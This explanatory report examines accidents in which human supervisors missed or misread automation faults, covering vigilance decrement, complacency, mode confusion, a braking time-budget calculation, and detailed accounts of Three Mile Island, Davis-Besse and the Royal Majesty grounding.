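# Accidents in which human supervisors missed or misread automation faults

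## What it means to supervise an automatic system

In supervisory control, an automatic system carries out a task while a person, the supervisor, watches it and is ready to step in if it fails. Operators of nuclear reactors work this way, as do airline pilots for most of a flight and, more recently, drivers whose cars can steer themselves. An automation fault occurs when the automatic system, or a part it relies on, does something other than what its users need. A component may have broken or a sensor may be sending bad readings, but a fault can also occur with nothing broken, when the system meets a situation its designers didn't provide for.

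A few accidents show what can happen when a supervisor misses a fault or misunderstands it. In 1979 operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did not realise that a valve had stuck open, and part of the reactor core melted. In 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447 lost control of an Airbus over the Atlantic minutes after its autopilot switched off, and all 228 people aboard died. In 2018 one of Uber's prototype self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a test operator sat at the wheel to watch the road. Since 2016 a number of Tesla cars have crashed, some fatally, while the company's driver-assistance software was steering.

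### From doing to watching

*The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018), written by a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, defines terms for how the person's job changes. The "loop", a term from control engineering, is the cycle of sensing a situation, acting on it and sensing the result. A driver who controls the car and monitors the road is in the loop, one who has handed over the controls but still monitors is on the loop, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The group treats these as points on a continuum, since a car that steers itself while pushing back against the driver's hands keeps that driver partly involved.

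A supervisor's job is to keep monitoring the system, which is hard when the task doesn't require constant attention. A driver steering by hand has to watch the road in order to steer, but nothing forces a driver supervising automatic steering to look. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge recognized the general problem early, and *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes her on the two kinds of task that automation leaves to the operator, monitoring and taking over.

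The first problem in monitoring is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* gives the example of someone at a lecture who takes in less as the hour goes on. Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of the effect in 1948. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the later research in *The vigilance decrement* and report that the drop in Mackworth's work was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for any system whose main safeguard is an instruction to pay attention.

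Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Some think watchers lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a signal from the background. Others think they remain as sensitive but grow more reluctant to report a doubtful signal. Klein and Feltmate trace this disagreement to two 1963 studies that reached opposite results. A later analysis that pooled 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in most of them. Two researchers, also in 1963, raised a simpler possibility, that people stop looking. In the data, a period of not looking is hard to distinguish from a combination of the other two effects. The difference matters for design because a brighter warning lamp may help a person who has lost sensitivity but does little for one who is looking away.

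These experiments show the direction of the effect better than its size, because some of the classic ones presented about thirty signals an hour, whereas a driver may wait months for a dangerous fault. A recent experiment comes closer to the supervisor's situation. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked twelve volunteers to watch a simplified autopilot display for about ninety minutes and judge whether each change the autopilot made was correct. Changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. People reacted more slowly after the longer gaps, so even a minute or so of idleness had a measurable effect. The sample was small, however, and the gaps were far shorter than the quiet periods on a night flight across an ocean.

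Automation complacency is a different problem, and it can be present from the first minute of a journey. It means that people check an automatic system less because it has usually worked. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. So making a system more reliable can make its supervisor worse at catching its failures. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* discusses systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of any error. Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years of continuous running, so an operator is unlikely to learn from experience that such a system can fail.

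The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not cure it. It appeared when other tasks competed for the person's attention. On this view, a busy pilot who checks the most dependable instrument least often is dividing attention sensibly rather than being lazy, but may miss the fault when that instrument is wrong.

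The remaining difficulty is that supervisors lose their feel for what the system is doing. A driver who has followed a satellite navigator through a strange city finds, when the signal drops, that she doesn't know which side of the river she is on, because she chose none of the turns herself. Merat and colleagues cite experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which pilots who had been out of the control loop were slower to detect changes in how the aircraft responded, and recovered less well, than pilots flying by hand. For cars, they wrote in 2018 that it was a common suggestion, without concrete evidence, that more automation leaves drivers less able to intervene. *Human control of AI systems* is less careful, naming both Three Mile Island and Air France 447 as out-of-the-loop accidents and calling the operators "powerless to act". The label may be fair, but whether it explains either accident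 depends on what the operators could see and how they interpreted it.

### Modes and handovers

A mode is a state of an automatic system that affects what a given input or display means. Caps Lock, for example, changes the letters that the same keystrokes produce. Mode confusion occurs when the supervisor believes the system is in one mode while it is in another, and acts on that belief. Someone who types a password with Caps Lock on and concludes that the password must be wrong has a harmless case of mode confusion. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that such an error requires both a user who has lost track of the current setting and a system that interprets the same input differently from one setting to the next.

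Cockpit automation has many modes. The flight director, for instance, is a pair of crossbars on a pilot's display that show which way to steer to follow the computed path. If the computer changes from holding a height to holding a rate of climb, the bars look the same but direct the pilot along a different path. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, by Sarter and Woods, describes keeping track of modes as an extra demand that flexible automation puts on its supervisor. Later studies of cockpits and ships bear on how often people fail to meet that demand. Knowing the name of the mode may not be enough. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* distinguishes between misidentifying the mode, failing to understand what the system does in that mode, and failing to predict its behaviour.

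In cars, the person's own duty can also change. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Merat and colleagues expected cars to carry several automated features at once, some needing supervision and some not, with changes from one to the other mid-trip. An override is an input by the person that cancels all or part of what the automation is doing, and a partial override adds to the confusion. For example, a driver who turns the wheel may switch off the automatic steering but leave the automatic speed control running.

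A handover is the passing of control from the machine to the person. In an announced handover, the machine gives a signal, such as a chime and a flashing message, and the person must respond. In an unannounced handover, the machine gives no signal, or none that the person can understand. The car drifts toward the barrier, or the display keeps showing a wrong value, and the supervisor must find the fault before acting. Level 2 systems depend on the driver to manage unannounced handovers, so the driver has to watch continuously.

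Even an announced handover can go wrong. A sudden alarm after hours of quiet can cause the startle effect, a brief disruption of thought and movement. Some cars also use driver monitoring, a set of sensors and warnings that checks whether the driver is attending, either with a camera or by measuring the turning force of hands on the steering wheel. According to *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, some systems are designed to switch themselves off when this monitoring detects an inattentive driver, so control passes to a person who, by the system's own measurement, isn't ready for it. The paper also notes that drivers can fool the steering-wheel sensor by hanging an object on the wheel.

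### The time budget

A supervisor's time budget runs from the first sign they could have noticed to the last moment when action would have prevented the accident. For a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle, basic mechanics is enough to calculate it.

Let the car travel at speed v, and let the driver need a reaction time r between noticing the obstacle and braking. During that time the car covers a distance vr. Steady braking at a deceleration a then stops the car over a further v²/(2a). The clear road the driver needs is the sum:

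d = vr + v²/(2a)

Dividing by v turns this distance into a time, namely how far away the obstacle is in seconds at the car's present speed:

t = r + v/(2a)

The driver must notice the obstacle at least t seconds before the car would hit it if nobody braked. The 2 is there because a car braking steadily to a stop averages half its starting speed, so it takes twice as long to cover the braking distance as it would at full speed.

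At 70 mph, v is 31.3 metres per second. If r is 1.5 seconds and a is 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car travels 47 metres while the driver reacts and 70 while braking. The formula gives 1.5 + 31.3/14, or about 3.7 seconds. To stop in time, the driver has to start braking at least 2.2 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle. If the obstacle came into view six seconds ahead, the time budget was therefore 3.8 seconds. Reacting takes 1.5 of those, so the driver could look elsewhere for the other 2.3.

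A driver who notices the obstacle 3 seconds ahead instead of 3.7 still hits it at about 40 mph, and one who notices it 2 seconds ahead hits it at about 62 mph. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 metres per second squared, the driver needs 5.4 seconds. If the obstacle is a slower car moving steadily in the same lane, the closing speed replaces v and the driver needs less time. Swerving can also take less room than stopping. The least certain number is r, because 1.5 seconds assumes a driver who is looking ahead and ready to brake. Experiments on how fast people take over from automation test that assumption.

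People who supervise automatic systems other than cars often have far more time to respond to a fault. An aircraft crew at cruising height may have minutes, and reactor operators may have hours. When supervisors have hours, slow reflexes cannot explain why they missed or misread a fault.

### Four questions for every accident

The ideas above reduce to four questions that apply equally to a reactor, an airliner and a car:

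1. What information did the machine have, and what did it display to the person?
2. What was the person attending to?
3. What state did the person believe the system was in?
4. How long did the person have?

The right fix depends on why the supervisor missed or misread the fault. If the machine had the information but never displayed it, more training for the supervisor would not address the cause. If the display was correct but the supervisor was watching a video, the problem was inattention and whatever allowed it. A supervisor who was paying close attention but held a false belief about the system needed a clearer display or a better understanding of the existing one. If the time available was shorter than the supervisor's reaction time, none of these changes would have helped.

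### How investigators work

Air accidents have the most settled investigation procedure. Under the international rules described in *Accident Investigation*, a fact sheet from ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, the country where the accident happened opens the inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each appoint a representative. A preliminary report is due within thirty days and a final one, if possible, within a year. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) states that the sole objective of an investigation is prevention and that any proceedings over blame are kept separate.

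In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and some road crashes, including several in which driver-assistance software was steering. Under its rules of procedure (NTSB, 2022), an investigation is a fact-finding proceeding with no opposing parties, which ends in "one or more probable causes" and in recommendations. The rules expressly exclude determining liability or blame as a purpose, and courts reach their own conclusions, which sometimes differ. Companies whose products were involved may join as parties and lend their engineers, although NTSB guidance limits their direct participation to the fact-finding phase. A presidential commission, rather than the NTSB, investigated the Three Mile Island accident.

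Much of the evidence comes from recorders. Aircraft operators must preserve flight and voice recordings after an accident, while investigators of car accidents work from whatever the vehicle and its maker logged. Recordings show clearly what the machine did and how many seconds passed, but they show much less about the person's attention unless a camera was filming. They offer only indirect evidence of what the person believed, such as a remark on the voice tape or a control movement that makes sense only if the pilot thought the aircraft was doing something else.

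Hindsight weakens reports built this way in two ways. The investigator knows which of a hundred indications mattered, and a reader who sees that one picked out on the page wonders how the supervisor, who saw all hundred, missed it. Hindsight also affects where an inquiry stops. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a recurring pattern in which people with a stake in the system blame those at the "sharp end", who work directly with the machine, for undermining equipment that otherwise worked as designed.

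Accident inquiries are also a biased sample, because the faults that supervisors catch rarely lead to one. Suppose a fault occurs a thousand times and supervisors miss it ten times, leading to ten reports. In eight of those reports, the supervisor was looking away. If supervisors were also looking away in 792 of the 990 cases where they caught the fault, the proportion is 80 percent in both groups. Investigators who have only the ten reports can't tell whether looking away made a difference.

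The only way to correct for studying accidents alone is to find some of the successes. Where records exist, this report also includes cases in which somebody met the same fault or a similar one and dealt with it. These cases are harder to find and less detailed. In the United States, for example, operators must preserve recordings of accidents and of incidents they have to report, and a fault that a pilot corrects in ten seconds may be neither.

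## Three Mile Island, 1979: a light that showed the command and not the valve

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurized water reactor. Pumps drove water through the hot core and around a closed loop at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), which kept it from boiling. Two steam generators transferred the loop's heat to a separate supply of water, called feedwater, which boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A tank connected to the loop, called the pressurizer, held water with a cushion of steam on top, which kept the pressure steady. Operators also judged how much water was in the whole loop by the water level in the pressurizer. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve at the top of the tank opened and let steam escape down a drain pipe into another tank. If the relief valve failed to close again, operators could shut a block valve in the same line. If the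 pressure fell too low, emergency cooling pumps forced more water into the loop. The core needed water even after a shutdown, because radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6 percent of the heat at full power.

### The first eight minutes

Four men were running the unit on the night of 28 March 1979: the shift supervisor William Zewe, the foreman Fred Scheimann, and the control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust. Just after 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps stopped. Scheimann's crew had been clearing a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater, and water had probably leaked into the air lines that operate its valves.

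At first the plant responded automatically. The turbine shut down within two seconds. With nothing carrying its heat away, the water in the reactor loop grew hotter, the pressure rose, and at 2,255 psi the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction, and the pressure started to fall. At about 13 seconds it reached 2,205 psi, where the relief valve should have closed. The electric power holding the valve open went off, but the valve stuck open, and steam and water kept leaving the loop.

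Meanwhile three emergency feedwater pumps had started, and at 14 seconds an operator noticed them running. No water was reaching the steam generators, because a valve was closed on each of the two pipes the pumps fed. He missed the two lights that showed this. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier, and investigators could not establish whether anyone had reopened them. The steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes. At about eight minutes Faust found the closed valves and opened them. The delay did little harm to the reactor, but the crew had to deal with a second problem while they were still looking for the first.

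By then the operators had already made the decision that mattered most, which was to cut back the emergency cooling water. Two minutes into the accident, the loop's pressure dropped to 1,640 psi and the emergency cooling pumps came on automatically, sending in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The pressurizer level kept rising, and the operators took this to mean that the loop was getting too full. About four and a half minutes into the accident, Frederick stopped one of the pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute later the water in the loop began to boil.

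Over the first 100 minutes the loop lost some 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of its capacity. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, a third of what the emergency pumps had been supplying. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left those pumps running.

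### Two hours with the valve open

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired the Essex Corporation, a human-factors firm, to reconstruct what the crew did in the first 150 minutes. According to *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980), trouble on the feedwater side kept the shift supervisor and one operator busy for most of the first hour. A valve there had failed, and the tank that collects condensed steam from the turbine was in danger of flooding, which could have disabled several more pumps.

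Shortly after 5 a.m. the four pumps that drove water round the reactor loop began to shake violently because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. Following written vibration limits, the crew stopped two pumps 74 minutes into the accident and the other two at 101 minutes, which ended the forced flow of water through the core. They hoped natural convection would keep the water circulating, but with so much steam in the loop, it carried away little heat.

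Between the two shutdowns, the operators attributed the water and rising pressure in the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, to a leak that readings suggested in one of the steam generators. They isolated that generator at about 87 minutes, and the pressure in the building fell slightly, which seemed to confirm their explanation.

By about 6 a.m., radiation alarms in the containment building gave the first evidence that some fuel rods had burst. At 6:22 the operators closed the block valve, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened, although Malone and colleagues put the closure about four minutes earlier. The pressure in the containment building dropped at once. Who thought of closing the valve remains in dispute. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, recalled asking about the block valve in a conference call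 shortly after 6 a.m. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but also that the crew tried it because they could think of nothing else.

Even then, nobody turned the emergency cooling back up for almost an hour. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal tubes around the fuel had failed on about 90 percent of the rods. Only about 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor loop, but the commission expected the accident to cost at least a billion dollars.

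### Why the crew thought the valve was shut

The control room had one red light for the relief valve, labeled to indicate that the valve was open when the light was on. The light came on when the control system sent power to open the valve and went out when the power stopped, regardless of the valve's actual position. So at 13 seconds, when the valve received its command to close but stuck open, the light went out.

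The plant added the light after an earlier failure. On 29 March 1978, a year before the accident, a blown fuse at Unit 2 led to a stuck-open relief valve, according to the NRC's record of the event. Malone and colleagues pointed out that a military design standard prohibited using an unlit lamp to show that an action had succeeded. A burned-out bulb would have looked the same as a closed valve, and the panel had no way to test the bulb.

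With the relief valve apparently shut, the operators turned to the pressurizer level. Their training had taught them to avoid "going solid", which means filling the loop and the pressurizer until no steam cushion is left. Pressure is hard to control in that state and can damage the equipment. The plant's technical specifications forbade it outside certain pressure tests. The training had taught them little about the danger of boiling in the loop. Frederick testified that the rapidly rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive", using the formal name for the emergency cooling pumps.

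The hole at the top of the pressurizer let the pressure fall until water in the reactor turned to steam, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, raising the level there. Between 20 and 60 minutes into the accident, the gauge read 380 to 395 inches, close to its 400-inch limit, while the loop as a whole was emptying. The level was a fair guide to the amount of water in the loop only as long as the loop was not boiling. That comes close to the definition of a mode, since the same reading meant different things before and after boiling began, and no display showed the operators that the change had happened.

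The written emergency procedure for a loss of coolant also fitted their view. It listed low pressure and a low pressurizer level as symptoms. The crew had low pressure and a high level, a combination that the procedure did not cover and that they had never met on the simulator. George Kunder, the duty officer, arrived at about 4:45 and was just as puzzled. He told investigators that in his experience pressure and level had always moved together. A member of the operating company's training staff later conceded under questioning that the procedure gave no criteria for when to cut back the emergency cooling, so the operators relied on what they had been taught about the level.

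There were signs that pointed the other way, and some appeared early.

| Contrary sign | When | Where it was displayed | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling pressure in the loop while its temperature held steady | From about 2 minutes | Main control room instruments, but finding the boiling point meant consulting curves in the written procedures | The steam cushion in the pressurizer had collapsed |
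| Drain pipe below the relief valve at up to 285°F | From the first minutes | Plant computer readings, with no gauge for flow in the pipe | Leftover heat, plus a leak they already knew about |
| High water in the containment building's sump | Alarm at 11 minutes | Alarm panel and plant computer, with another gauge in the auxiliary building | Unknown source, later a steam generator leak |
| Burst disc on the tank that received the valve's discharge | 15 minutes | Panel 8A, outside the main operating area, with no chart of past readings | Known within the hour, but not traced to the relief valve |
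| Rising neutron count in the core | 20 minutes | Neutron instruments | Not recognized as a sign of steam in the core |
| Shaking reactor coolant pumps | Alarms from about 22 minutes | Back panel 10, seven feet up and about 20 feet from the pump controls | A danger to the pumps |

The drain pipe's temperature was the strongest clue that the relief valve was open. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But the valves had been leaking for weeks before the accident, and the pipe had stayed well above 130°F without anyone closing the block valve. The crew had learned to discount high readings, and Zewe remembered normal ones of around 198°F. He knew that the relief valve had just opened once, so he expected the pipe to be hot and slow to cool, but his training had not covered how hot it would get or how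 long it would stay hot. He recalled a reading of about 230°F, while the recorded data reached 285°F.

The procedure for a failed relief valve also listed the pressure and temperature of the drain tank as primary symptoms. An operator had to leave the main controls to check them, which Malone and colleagues considered unworkable while the crew was running the plant by hand.

### What the control room added

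More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the system could not suppress the trivial ones. The Kemeny Commission found that the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Faust told investigators that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel, because "it wasn't giving us any useful information." Alarms were a poor signal even on an ordinary day. A shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 lit.

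Malone and colleagues built a full-size mock-up of the control room from 280 photographs mounted on foam boards and had members of the night's crew walk through their actions in it. They also measured the real panels. The room had about 750 alarm windows, not sorted by priority. An operator shorter than 95 percent of men, standing at the front controls, could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the upright panels. Displays on the panel sections for the reactor loop, pressurizer and feedwater side failed 91 percent of the applicable design criteria. A red light could have any of 14 meanings depending on where it was. Operators had altered labels in about 800 places.

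To check whether Three Mile Island's control room was unusually bad for its age, the Essex team also measured two others of the same age, at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and Oconee in South Carolina. In a sample of 100 components at each plant, operators had added or changed labels on 43 at Three Mile Island and on 65 at Calvert Cliffs, so improvised labels were not peculiar to Three Mile Island. It did stand out for its hidden displays. Oconee had two hidden indicator lights, and Calvert Cliffs had no hidden displays in its main area. The designers of both plants had tried out their panels on a mock-up before building them, which the designers of Three Mile Island had not done. Malone and colleagues acknowledged that two plants are too few to represent an industry, but the comparison does show that engineers of the period knew how to do better.

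The control room met the human-engineering standards then in force for reactors, which required very little. The operating company's training programme met all government requirements, though operators spent only 5 percent of their training time on a simulator, the best place to practise diagnosing a fault.

It is harder to say which of the defects mattered, but the relief-valve light and the missing display of boiling probably mattered much more than the tag over another light, because the operators acted directly on what they believed about the valve and the water. People remember the tag, but the crew corrected the fault it hid at eight minutes, and that fault had no significant effect on the outcome.

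### Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

Another crew had already faced the same fault on 24 September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes it as a new plant still being brought up to power, with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor nearly identical to Three Mile Island's. A false signal cut the feedwater to one steam generator. According to the NRC's summary, the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, the water in the loop reached its boiling point within six minutes, and the pressurizer level rose to its maximum. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes, according to another NRC document.

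The operators at Davis-Besse also misread the level and interfered with the emergency cooling. According to the account given with *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by the Davis-Besse shift supervisor Mike Derivan, the first twenty minutes went almost exactly as they later did at Three Mile Island. Then Derivan realized what was happening. The crew closed the block valve about 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck, by the Kemeny Commission's count, or about 25 by the NRC's. The Three Mile Island crew took roughly six times as long.

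The same mistake did less damage at Davis-Besse because the reactor was running at 9 percent power and had not run for long, so its fuel held far less radioactive material and gave off much less heat after the shutdown. The mistake also lasted longer at Three Mile Island.

It is less clear why Derivan's crew found the valve sooner. His control room had the same misleading combination of high level and low pressure. But only one of his steam generators had lost its feedwater, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island had two dry steam generators, then a flooding condensate tank, then shaking pumps. Derivan's valve also opened nine times in quick succession, which may have drawn more attention to it than the single opening at Three Mile Island did. And at Three Mile Island, the known leak offered a harmless explanation for a hot drain pipe. Any of these differences could have delayed the Three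 Mile Island crew, though one man's sudden insight may account for much of the gap.

A third case concerns the display itself, but the evidence for it is weak. A reader's comment on Devanney's blog, which attributes this to the report of a later NRC inquiry, says that operators at Beznau, a Swiss plant, found their stuck relief valve in about three minutes. Their control room had a mechanical indicator of the valve's real position. If that is right, the crew could see the fault on the indicator without having to infer it.

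The lesson of Davis-Besse was available well before March 1979. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memorandum urging the company to give operators clear instructions not to cut off the emergency cooling. He thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core. An NRC official warned of the same error in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, analysed how the level could rise while pressure fell and sent his report to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to answer. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC passed any of this on to the companies that ran the reactors. Babcock & Wilcox also did not tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident.

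A warning sent to Three Mile Island might still not have reached the operators. The operating company used analysts without nuclear backgrounds to screen reports from other plants, and their summaries could take months to reach the training department, which gave one two-hour class a year on them.

### Whose error

In its overview, the Kemeny Commission called "inappropriate operator action" the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. In the same paragraph, it wrote that, given the defects in training, procedures, control room design and the handling of earlier incidents, "an accident like Three Mile Island was eventually inevitable."

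The two statements are compatible. The first concerns what happened that morning, when a different decision about the emergency pumps would have saved the core. The second concerns any crew put in the same position over the years. At Davis-Besse, a different crew trained on the same type of reactor made the same first mistake, which supports the second statement. A government study done before the accident also supports it. Given the study's estimate of the probability that a small leak would lead to core damage, the commission thought one such accident should have been expected in the more than 400 years of reactor operation American plants had accumulated. Yet nine earlier sticking valves had not destroyed a core. Any one crew had a good chance of avoiding core damage, so the word "eventually" is important in the commission's sentence.

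Malone and colleagues agreed that the operators had made serious errors but denied that deficiencies in the operators had caused them. They found no sign of fatigue or poor reasoning. Zewe had scored highest of all the unit's operators on the latest requalification examination, and the two control room operators with scores on file were in the upper half. Malone and colleagues attributed the errors to the equipment, the procedures and the training. In their view, the one that might count as plain human error was that somebody, for reasons never established, had closed the emergency feedwater valves without making it known. They also endorsed a November 1979 memo by M. I. Cotton that criticized the NRC's own investigation for implying that the operators were at fault when they had acted on the information and training they were given.

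The Essex study was part of a larger inquiry that the NRC commissioned from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. Rogovin's group reported in January 1980 that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware. That conclusion shifts responsibility from the operators and their control panels to the companies and the regulator that had left known problems alone.

Derivan's defence of the operators is that they did what they had been trained to do, and it carries weight because he was the one who found the valve. The defence is strongest on the decision to cut the emergency cooling. It is weaker on the drain pipe, because a written procedure required the crew to close the block valve at 130°F, though the company had let that instruction lapse for weeks. It is also incomplete. According to the Kemeny Commission's account, falling pressure with a steady temperature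 should have alerted any operator to a loss of coolant, and people who understood the physics could have worked that out from the instruments in front of them. Whether these operators should have understood the physics is again a question about their training. The researcher Madeleine Elish has argued more generally that the nearest human tends to be blamed for the failure of a whole system.

### The four questions

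The plant did not measure the relief valve's position. A lamp in the control room showed only the command sent to the valve, and it went out 13 seconds into the accident, when the valve was commanded to close. Operators could have inferred the leak from temperature and pressure readings, but these were displayed in scattered places. The plant had no display of the flow through the valve, the water level in the core or the onset of boiling.

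The crew paid attention to the plant throughout the accident. The alarms began at once, so the vigilance decrement played no part. The crew watched the pressurizer level from the first minute, and two of them worked on the feedwater side for most of the first hour. Complacency had built up in the weeks before the accident, when everyone got used to a hot drain pipe and dozens of lit alarms.

From 13 seconds into the accident, the operators believed that the relief valve was shut. At some point before four and a half minutes, they also came to believe that the loop held too much water, and they held this belief longer. They closed the block valve 2 hours 22 minutes into the accident but did not turn the emergency cooling up again until 7:20 a.m., almost an hour later.

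The crew's time to find the fault began at about two minutes, when the pressure was falling, or at 11 minutes at the latest, with the sump alarm. When it ended is less certain, but the last coolant pumps stopped at 101 minutes and there was evidence of burst fuel rods by two hours, so about an hour and a half is a reasonable estimate. The crew spent that time working hard on the wrong problem. Malone and colleagues noted that several of the correct decisions, including the recognition that the relief valve was open, came from staff who had just arrived and did not share the crew's expectations.

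### What changed afterwards

The NRC required plants to display the relief valve's actual position in the control room and to install instruments that show how close the water in the loop is to boiling. Plant owners had to review their control rooms for human-factors defects. They also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as a core losing its cooling, without first identifying the accident. Simulator training expanded, and operators now practise on simulators that copy their own control rooms. In late 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to share lessons among plants.

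The NRC also put an engineer, the shift technical adviser, on call for every shift to stand back from the controls and ask what is wrong with the plant. The newcomers at 6 a.m. had done much the same by accident. The reform depends on the adviser being available. The NRC's *Issue 125* records that a review after a total loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse in June 1985 found that most plants had an adviser in the control room or immediately available, while three had a deficiency.

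The relief valves continued to stick from time to time. In *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability* (PORV is the industry's abbreviation for the relief valve), the NRC considered a system that would close off a stuck valve without waiting for an operator to notice. An earlier evaluation had found that switching from manual to automatic control would bring only small benefits.

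## Mode confusion in cockpits and on a ship's bridge, 1980–2008

Four years after Three Mile Island, Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how automating a plant could make the work left to its operators harder. She wrote mainly about process industries, where operators watch continuous production from a control room, and took some examples from aircraft. The three accidents in this section, two in the air and one at sea, happened in the following decade.

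### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge writes that designers may regard operators as unreliable and so automate as much of their work as possible. But designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Designers also leave operators every task they can't work out how to automate, which can result in an arbitrary collection of jobs with little thought given to supporting the person who does them.

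One of those jobs is taking over when the automation fails, which requires manual skill. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process smoothly from one steady level to another with very few adjustments, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only watching may control the plant like a beginner. He may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over only when something is already wrong.

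An operator's knowledge fades as well. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.

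The operator's other job is monitoring. Bainbridge took Mackworth's vigilance experiments to mean that nobody, however motivated, can do it well for long. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect the faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator often can't check the computer's decisions either, because the computer was installed to process more information, and faster, than a person can.

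She ended by predicting that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" reviews other people's studies and contains no new experiments. She calls monitoring "humanly impossible", which is stronger than the vigilance experiments justify. She argues that automation moves the difficulty to the rare occasions when it needs help, not that it makes performance worse overall. She cites a simulator experiment in which people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. One of her recommendations is that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a control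 system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it.

### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later its GPS receiver briefly lost the satellite signal because the antenna cable was coming apart at its connection. By 13:12 the signal was gone for the rest of the voyage. At 22:25 the next evening the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million. Based on these times, the error lasted about 33 and a half hours, although the NTSB's text gives more than 34.

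When the receiver lost the satellite signals, it switched to dead reckoning, a mode that estimated the ship's position from its heading and speed without allowing for wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea slowly pushed the ship to the west-southwest, and the autopilot, which steered by the estimated positions, did not correct for the drift.

The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in all, then displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position. The letters were very small, on a screen about 3 inches by 3.5, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant, and they read positions off that screen every hour to plot on a paper chart. All testified that they had not seen the letters.

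An officer at the console saw the ship following its planned track on a radar display with an electronic map. The display looked exactly as it did when satellite positioning was working. Like the operators who misread the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, the officers mistook an indirect indication for a measurement.

Raytheon programmed its GPS receiver to mark data as invalid when the receiver switched to dead reckoning, but STN Atlas did not program its autopilot to check for that mark. STN Atlas's designers expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellite signals to send blank positions or stop sending. The industry's data standard had no code for a receiver that had switched to dead reckoning.

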